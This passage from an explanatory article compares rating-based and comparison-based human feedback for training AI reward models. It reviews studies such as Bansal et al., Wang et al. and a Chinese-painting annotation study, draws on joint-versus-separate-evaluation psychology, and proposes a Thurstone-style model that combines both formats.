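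Wu also tested whether the damage affects which responses a developer would select. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the response it scored highest, and the clean reward model then scored the selections. Selection by the clean model raised the clean model's score by 0.335 on its scale, while selection by the model trained on 50% swapped labels raised it by almost nothing. Yet every reward model gave its own selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew. This is bound to happen when a model selects by its own scores, so a rising score during selection is not evidence of improvement.

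The clean model had an advantage in this test because it graded its own choices. It had also learned from comparisons, so its grades measure how far each selection satisfied the preferences that comparisons record. A reward model with the side-by-side weights for depth and polish would have passed the test easily.

### Testing reward models in both formats

To detect a change of weights, a researcher has to test the reward model in a format it wasn't trained on. Bansal and colleagues did this in 2023 with small models. They trained one reward model on about 24,600 ratings and another on comparisons. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced both sets of data, and it also judged responses in their study of disagreement between formats. The rating model learned to predict each score. The comparison model used the Bradley–Terry loss, which doesn't allow for ties, so the researchers dropped the tied comparisons,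 nearly half of the total.

For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model then picked the best of 64 responses from the chatbot Alpaca-7B. Crowdworkers judged the picks against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Some workers compared the two responses. Others rated each one separately, and the higher score won, with a tie counting as half a win. The table shows how many percentage points selection added to the win rate of a random Alpaca response.

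| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

A developer who tested only with comparisons would conclude that comparison data were worth twice as much as ratings. When the test uses ratings, however, the rating-trained model is 0.7 points ahead. If the comparison-trained model had learned more about quality, it should have done better on both tests.

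Coarse ratings could explain part of the result. They produce ties, which pull win rates towards 50%, so the same improvement looks smaller when people rate than when they compare. But ties should have reduced both gains, and the gain from rating-trained selection hardly changed.

Chance is harder to rule out. Bansal and colleagues show 95% intervals only as bars on a chart, but the sample size allows a rough estimate. With 553 instructions and one worker per judgement, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points. The comparison-trained model led by 5.9 points when people compared, with a margin of nearly 6. The change in that lead between the tests matters more. It fell from 5.9 to −0.7, a change of 6.6 points, with a margin of about 8 if all the win rates are independent. The true margin is probably smaller because the tests used the same instructions and allowed ties, but the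 human results alone are only suggestive.

Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern in several variations. Two used GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of crowdworkers as the judge. Of these, one used a different, smaller network as the reward model, and the other trained Alpaca on the selected responses. Another variation also used the smaller network, but converted the ratings into pairs and used the Bradley–Terry loss for both kinds of data. The table shows the comparison-trained model's lead in percentage points.

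| Variation | Lead when judged by comparison | Lead when judged by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original, human judges | 5.9 | −0.7 |
| Smaller reward model | 3.4 | −5.7 |
| Alpaca trained on the selected responses | 1.3 | −1.0 |
| Ratings converted into pairs | 2.3 | −4.0 |

Both reward models in the last row used the same loss function, so the difference between them must have come from the judgements or from which pairs were left after ties were removed. The sign of the difference is the same across four rows, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though the last three rows share much of their data. The pattern is also less surprising with an AI judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied the training labels, so a model that learned to predict its ratings should do well when the same judge gives ratings again.

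Neither reward model was trained on human judgements. The experiment therefore shows that reward models can learn different things from an AI judge's ratings and its comparisons, and suggests that people notice the difference. It doesn't show how much reward models trained on human ratings and human comparisons would differ.

### Later tests

No later study appears to have repeated the full design, with human judges testing both kinds of reward model in both formats. Wang and colleagues came closest, using the Nvidia dataset, in which annotators scored two responses and then said which was better. They trained reward models on it from Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model than Alpaca, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better.

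| Training data and method | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness scores first, then comparisons with the multiplied loss | 93.7% |

The model trained on scores did slightly better on the pairwise test than both models trained on comparisons alone, so matching the format of training to that of testing doesn't always help. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the annotators saw both responses when they scored them. If side-by-side viewing changed how they weighted different qualities, it would have affected their scores as well as their choices. Many of the test pairs also contrasted a correct answer with an incorrect one, or a refusal with compliance with a harmful request, and a moderate change in weighting wouldn't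 reverse those preferences.

Other studies found advantages for each format. *AIR* (2025), which used AI models as annotators, got the best-performing language models by having the annotator score one response at a time and building training pairs from the scores. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) reviews cases in which researchers already had a number for each item but trained on pairs. This improved the accuracy of mathematical reasoning in one study and the ordering of speech recordings by quality in another. In a 2017 experiment with Atari games, neither method was consistently better. These cases test the loss function more than the format of the judgement. A reward model trained on pairs built from separate scores can learn which score was higher, but not anything that a judge would have noticed only by seeing the two items together.

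## Choosing and combining the two formats

Someone who asks a chatbot about mortgages usually gets one answer. If people prefer answer A when they see two answers together but prefer B when they see each alone, the developer has to decide which preference the reward model should learn.

### The case for judging side by side

A second item gives judges facts that a single item can't, and without them, they may rely on worse evidence. Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012) tested this in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*. Students did two rounds of a task, either adding up two-digit numbers or finding words in a grid of letters. Another 554 participants played employers. Some saw one candidate, while others saw a man and a woman together. Employers were told each candidate's gender and first-round score, knew that the average score was 10, and could choose a candidate they had seen or a random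 one from the pool. They earned a dollar for each correct answer their chosen candidate had given in the second round.

First-round scores predicted second-round scores, but gender did not. The table shows how often employers chose two of the candidates in the arithmetic task.

| Candidate | Seen alone | Seen together |
|---|---|---|
| Man who scored 9 | 65% | 3% |
| Woman who scored 10 | 44% | 57% |

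Across both tasks, about 51% of employers chose the lower-scoring candidate in separate evaluation, compared with about 8% in joint evaluation. Part of that drop comes from the number of options, since random choice would give 50% with the two options in separate evaluation and 33% with the three in joint evaluation. Candidates whose gender fitted the stereotype for the task also lost their advantage in joint evaluation.

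The study gives stronger evidence that joint evaluation made employers attend to scores than that it reduced the effect of gender. When Bohnet and colleagues estimated both changes in one regression, only the change for scores remained statistically significant. In every pair, one candidate had scored 10 and the other 9, so employers always had a relevant number to go by. The study doesn't show what they would have done with two equal scores, when gender might have been the most visible difference left. Annotators often compare responses of about equal quality, without scores to guide them.

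A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that comparison isn't the only way to remove the gender gap. Employers saw one candidate at a time but learned the candidate's second-round score, which determined the employers' pay, and the gap disappeared. Information about the usual range of distortion similarly made comparison unnecessary for people who priced one disc changer.

### The case for judging alone

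The opposing argument is that people should judge a response in the conditions in which someone will use it. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues illustrate this with two loudspeakers at the same price, one handsome and one ugly but slightly better-sounding. In the shop, a customer can hear the difference and may buy the ugly one. At home she has nothing to compare the sound with but still sees the speaker every day, so she might have been happier with the handsome one. The example is hypothetical, though it fits the evidence for distinction bias.

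The psychologist Eldar Shafir argues that people tend to write policies while comparing several scenarios, but the cases those policies govern usually arrive one at a time. A developer who writes rules for a chatbot after studying pairs of responses could face the same mismatch.

Hsee and colleagues think joint evaluation is better in most cases because it makes trade-offs explicit. In their view, it suits someone who wants the objectively most valuable option, while separate evaluation may suit someone who wants the best experience of an option she will use on its own. They acknowledge that owners sometimes compare after buying, for example when a neighbour has the other loudspeaker. Chatbot users can also compare, by asking for a second answer.

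Sunstein argues that neither mode is reliable in itself, since each can give a quality too little or too much weight. Both modes also allow manipulation. A seller could show a product alone to hide a weakness, or beside a poor one to make it look good. Sunstein thinks the choice of mode should depend on the goal, such as consumer welfare or preventing discrimination.

For chatbot answers, the goal may differ from one quality to another. If an answer leaves out a fee, the omission can cost the user money whether or not she notices it, so there is more reason to use the format that reveals it. A slightly livelier tone helps her only if she notices it. If she would notice it only beside a duller answer, the extra weight it gets in a comparison doesn't benefit her.

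### Outcomes that could decide between them

An experiment could settle part of the dispute by testing which format better predicts outcomes for users. Researchers would have people judge many pairs in both formats and keep the pairs where the formats favour different responses. They would then give each response to a different, randomly chosen user and measure users' satisfaction and whether they completed their task. For the mortgage question, the task might be to find the cheapest loan after fees.

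If the smallest difference worth detecting is a success rate of 50% for one format's winners and 60% for the other's, about 800 users would usually be enough, with two users for each of 400 conflicting pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the two formats picked opposite winners in 12% of pairs. At that rate, people would have to judge about 3,300 pairs in both formats to find 400 conflicts. Random error causes some of those conflicts, which would make any real difference look smaller, so the researchers should repeat the judgements before choosing the pairs.

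Some experiments outside AI have measured outcomes, and the better format differed between them. In the hiring study, joint evaluation led employers to choose candidates with better records, and those records predicted later performance. In Hsee and Zhang's chocolate experiment, people who compared the options overestimated how much pleasure the larger chocolate would give. A retrospective study that Hsee and colleagues cite asked people about decisions that had turned out very well or very badly. The good and bad decisions differed most in whether people had considered alternatives, although knowing the outcome may have affected their memories. Bansal and colleagues and Dsouza and Kovatchev compared judgements of AI responses with other judgements, so we can't tell from their results which format better predicts users' success.

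Satisfaction and task success could also conflict. Users might be happier with the friendly answer but pay less after reading the thorough one, and the developer would then have to choose between the two aims.

### Combining ratings and comparisons of the same items

A developer can collect both comparisons and ratings and combine them. Zhao and colleagues did this for Chinese paintings, taking the order mainly from the comparisons and the numerical scale from the ratings.

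For each category of painting and each aesthetic dimension, they picked three to six anchors, paintings rated near 2, 3 or 4 with little disagreement among the experts. They then ran through the comparisons 150 times using Elo updates, a method from chess that raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, by more when the result is surprising. After each pass, they moved the anchors 15% of the way back towards the scores their ratings implied. Finally, they used an S-shaped curve to convert all the scores to the 1–5 scale.

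As a check, they fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties, using the same anchors. The two sets of scores differed by 0.16 points on average and implied the same result for 98.5% of pairs. Without anchors, the average difference rose to 0.28.

This agreement shows that the choice of algorithm mattered little once the anchors were in place. It doesn't show that the scores are right, because both methods used the same comparisons, anchors and curve. At most six of the 50 paintings in each group served as anchors, so most of the ratings had no direct effect on the result. If seeing two paintings together changed how much weight experts gave a feature, the combined scores would largely keep that change while looking like ordinary ratings.

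Another of the paper's results is consistent with this. Zhao and colleagues trained an AI scorer on a model's own comparisons, and its scores correlated more strongly with the combined scores (rank correlation 0.709) than with the experts' average ratings (0.621). The combined scores may contain less random error than the average ratings. They may also resemble the AI's scores because both derive from comparisons.

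Comparisons also take more time than ratings. A ranking from one expert's comparisons, which took about seven hours, had a correlation of 0.860 with the full panel's comparison ranking. A ranking from three experts' ratings, which took about an hour and a half in total, had a correlation of 0.910 with the full panel's rating ranking. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because three members of a five-person panel will usually resemble it more than one will. Still, they suggest that a developer with a few hours of expert time could get a stable order from ratings. Half as many comparisons might also have been enough. When the researchers simulated smaller samples with an AI judge, the ranking had nearly stopped improving well before the sample reached the number of pairs the experts judged.

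### Ratings to screen, comparisons to order the leaders

Many comparisons are wasted on items that were never going to win. Goldberger and Rudi designed a method for picking the best few items from a large pool on a limited budget, using thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings as well as comparisons. After each answer, an algorithm updates its estimate of every item's quality, then selects the next judgement that should most reduce expected mistakes near the cut-off relative to its cost.

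They tested the method in simulations with 10 to 160 items. Ratings were right 75% of the time and comparisons 85%, and a comparison cost two or three times as much as a rating. The algorithm spent most of the first half of its budget on ratings, spread almost evenly at first and then concentrated on the better items. In the second half, it gradually shifted to comparing items near the cut-off.

Goldberger and Rudi measured performance by how much worse the chosen items were than the true best ones. This loss was between 1.3 and 16 times as large with ratings alone as with a mix of ratings and comparisons. When a comparison cost twice as much as a rating, comparisons alone did about as well as the mix. Raising that ratio from two to three increased the loss by 57% to 167% for comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% for the mix.

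A simpler rule, spending half the budget on ratings and the rest on comparisons, came fairly close to the adaptive method in some cases. With 40 items, a budget equal to the cost of 160 ratings, and comparisons that cost three times as much as ratings, that would mean 80 ratings followed by 26 comparisons. The adaptive method did better in 22 of 24 set-ups, by up to 29%, and its worse results in the other two could have been due to chance.

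Screening with ratings saves more time when a comparison takes much longer than a rating. In the painting study, an expert spent roughly 40 seconds on a pair and 30 seconds on a single painting, a much smaller difference than the simulations assumed. At that ratio, screening would probably save little time. It should save more when the items are long texts, because a comparison requires reading twice as much.

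Goldberger and Rudi also assumed that one underlying quality determines both kinds of answer. If people weigh qualities differently in the two formats, a rating screen can remove items that would have won the comparisons. In the earlier example of depth and polish, Response J scored 4.8 alone and 6.4 beside another response, so a screen that kept only responses rated above 5 would remove it before any comparison. Developers could estimate how often this happens by passing a random sample of low-rated responses to the comparison stage.

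### Training on both kinds of label

Developers can also leave the two kinds of label separate and train one reward model on both. Wang and colleagues got their best result by training first on helpfulness scores and then on comparisons. Some later methods produce a model that scores one response at a time, but they use less new human evidence than one might expect.

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on preference pairs, without human scores. The model writes criteria suited to the prompt and scores a single response against them. During training, it assesses each response in a pair several times without seeing the other. An assessment of the preferred response earns a reward if its score is above the rejected response's average, and an assessment of the rejected response earns one if its score is below the preferred response's average.

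The table compares an 8-billion-parameter version with a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size trained on the same data. In the last two rows, each model picked the best of eight answers, and another AI compared each pick with an answer from a third model.

| Test | Bradley–Terry | PaTaRM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench | 86.3% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy on RMBench, which varies the style of the responses | 70.3% | 78.7% |
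| Win rate of the picks, answers from a small model | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Win rate of the picks, answers from GPT-4o-mini | 59.9% | 59.9% |

The improvement on RMBench may come from writing out criteria rather than from scoring responses one at a time. The same language model with no reward training reached 71.0% on that test, slightly above the Bradley–Terry version. Because the training labels came from comparisons, the finished model learned to predict which response people prefer side by side, even though it scores only one at a time.

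Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, used both scores and pairs to train a reward model for generated and edited images. They began with about 48,000 examples that an AI model had scored and human experts had checked and adjusted. They then trained on about 4,000 pairs, using the reward model's own scores to decide which image in each pair was better. The pairs could help the model separate close cases but contained no new information about what people prefer when they see two images.

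Bai and colleagues also found that adding a Bradley–Terry objective to a model that gives scores on a fixed scale pushed scores towards the two ends, because the objective keeps rewarding a larger gap even when the order is already correct. They solved this by stopping the reward once the scores were far enough apart. This keeps moderate scores possible, but it can't correct a preference that the comparison format has distorted.

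### Cheaper changes to collection

Showing annotators fixed reference examples is one of several small changes that can reduce particular distortions without a new training method. Before rating, Zhao and colleagues' experts studied paintings that illustrated the levels of the scale on each dimension, and they could look at them again at any time. Such examples give everyone the same idea of the range, which should reduce the influence of the other items in the queue and make hard qualities easier to judge one item at a time. But people can still use the scale differently. One expert gave an extreme score, 1 or 5, 10% of the time, and another 81%. A different set of examples could also produce different ratings, because annotators judge each item in the context of the examples they have seen.

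Allowing ties and asking how strong a preference is would reduce the number of arbitrary winners. Bansal and colleagues discarded ties, but developers needn't, because a tie is evidence that two items are close. In the model that Zhao and colleagues used for their check, if two equally good items tie 33% of the time, items with scores 2 points apart tie 24% of the time and items 4 points apart tie 12%. But people differ in how readily they call a tie. Among the painting experts, the rate ranged from zero to 26%, and those who called more ties tended to agree less with the group. Ties also don't help when an irrelevant feature such as length sways an annotator, who may report a strong preference for the longer answer.

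Side-by-side scores can also show how strong a preference is, as in the SAM Audio protocol, but they are a poor guide to how good each item is. According to Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options*, six experiments by Hsee and France Leclerc found that above-average products seemed less attractive when people saw two together, while below-average ones seemed more attractive. Both scores can change without changing which item ranks higher, so a developer who wants to know whether a response is good enough to release should have people judge it alone.

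If annotators see a response with only one alternative, its apparent quality may depend heavily on that alternative. Pairing it with several others averages out much of this contrast and connects more of the responses to one another. In the painting study, a chain of at most two comparisons linked any two paintings. But varying the partners doesn't remove the effect if a response makes every partner look worse, or if seeing any pair changes how much weight annotators give a quality.

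Repeating a sample of items in both formats shows how much of the disagreement between them is random error, if the sample is large enough. The 30 repeated pairs per expert in the painting study are too few to measure one person's consistency well. If an expert agrees with herself on 85% of them, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. Pooling all 15 experts' repeats reduces it to about 3 points. Repeats can't reveal a stable bias, such as a constant preference for longer answers.

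### A joint model of ratings and choices

A statistical model can use both kinds of answer and estimate how they differ. Goldberger and Rudi's model is a useful starting point because it gives each item one scale value, θ, that determines ratings and choices alike. The version below adds a term for the difference between formats. Suppose annotators give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a response they see alone, and choose the better response when they see two:

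P(thumbs-up for A) = Φ(θ_A − *t*)

P(A beats B) = Φ( *b* [ θ_A − θ_B + *g*(*x*_A − *x*_B) ] )

Φ is the normal curve from Thurstone's model, and *t* is the quality at which a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down are equally likely. The factor *b* measures how precise comparisons are relative to ratings. The variable *x* is a separately measured feature of the response, such as completeness, and *g* is the extra weight each point of *x* gets in a comparison. If *g* is zero, the formats differ only in precision, as Goldberger and Rudi assume.

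As in Thurstone's model, the unit of the scale is arbitrary. The equations above fix it by setting the precision of ratings to 1.

Two pairs are enough to show how data can identify *g*:

| Pair | Thumbs-up when seen alone | Difference in completeness | Result side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 84%, B 69% | None | 76% choose A |
| C and D | C 69%, D 84% | C ahead by 2 points | 76% choose C |

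On the normal curve, 84% corresponds to 1.0, 69% to 0.5 and 76% to 0.7. A is therefore ahead of B by 0.5 in the ratings. Since the two are equally complete, 0.7 = *b* × 0.5, so *b* is 1.4. C is behind D by 0.5 in the ratings but wins the comparison, so

0.7 = 1.4 × (−0.5 + 2*g*),

which makes *g* 0.5. Each point of completeness adds half a unit in comparisons beyond its effect on the ratings. A model without *g* would have predicted that only 24% would choose C.

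Neither format alone is enough to identify *g*. It doesn't appear in the equation for ratings, and with comparisons alone, different scale values could explain the same choices without it. Even with both formats, if the more complete response always had a proportionally higher rating, a larger *b* would explain the choices just as well as a positive *g*. A real study would therefore need many pairs in which completeness and ratings don't rise together, and enough judgements of each response to estimate its scale value.

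A change in threshold could also look like a format effect if annotators whose queues contain mostly weak responses accept lower quality, and incomplete responses appear mainly in those queues. Assigning responses to queues at random and giving annotators the same reference examples would help prevent this, and each annotator could have her own threshold. Collecting a separate thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each response while both are in view would show how much of *g* comes from seeing them together and how much from having to choose.

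Goldberger and Rudi cite a 2020 study by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues in which one scale value fitted people's ratings and comparisons well, as long as the two could differ in precision. That is some evidence that *g* is often small. But the overall fit could still be good if a shift reversed the order only for pairs whose qualities conflict. The model also can't detect a shift in a quality that nobody has measured.

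Once the developer has an estimate of *g*, the reward for a response could be

θ + *k* × *g* × *x*,

where *k* is 0 to follow separate judgements and 1 to follow side-by-side ones. The experiment on users' outcomes could help set *k*, by showing how much completeness improves their success beyond what the ratings predict. Each quality could have its own *g* and *k*. A developer might keep the full shift for completeness, because of the missing fee, and remove it for length.
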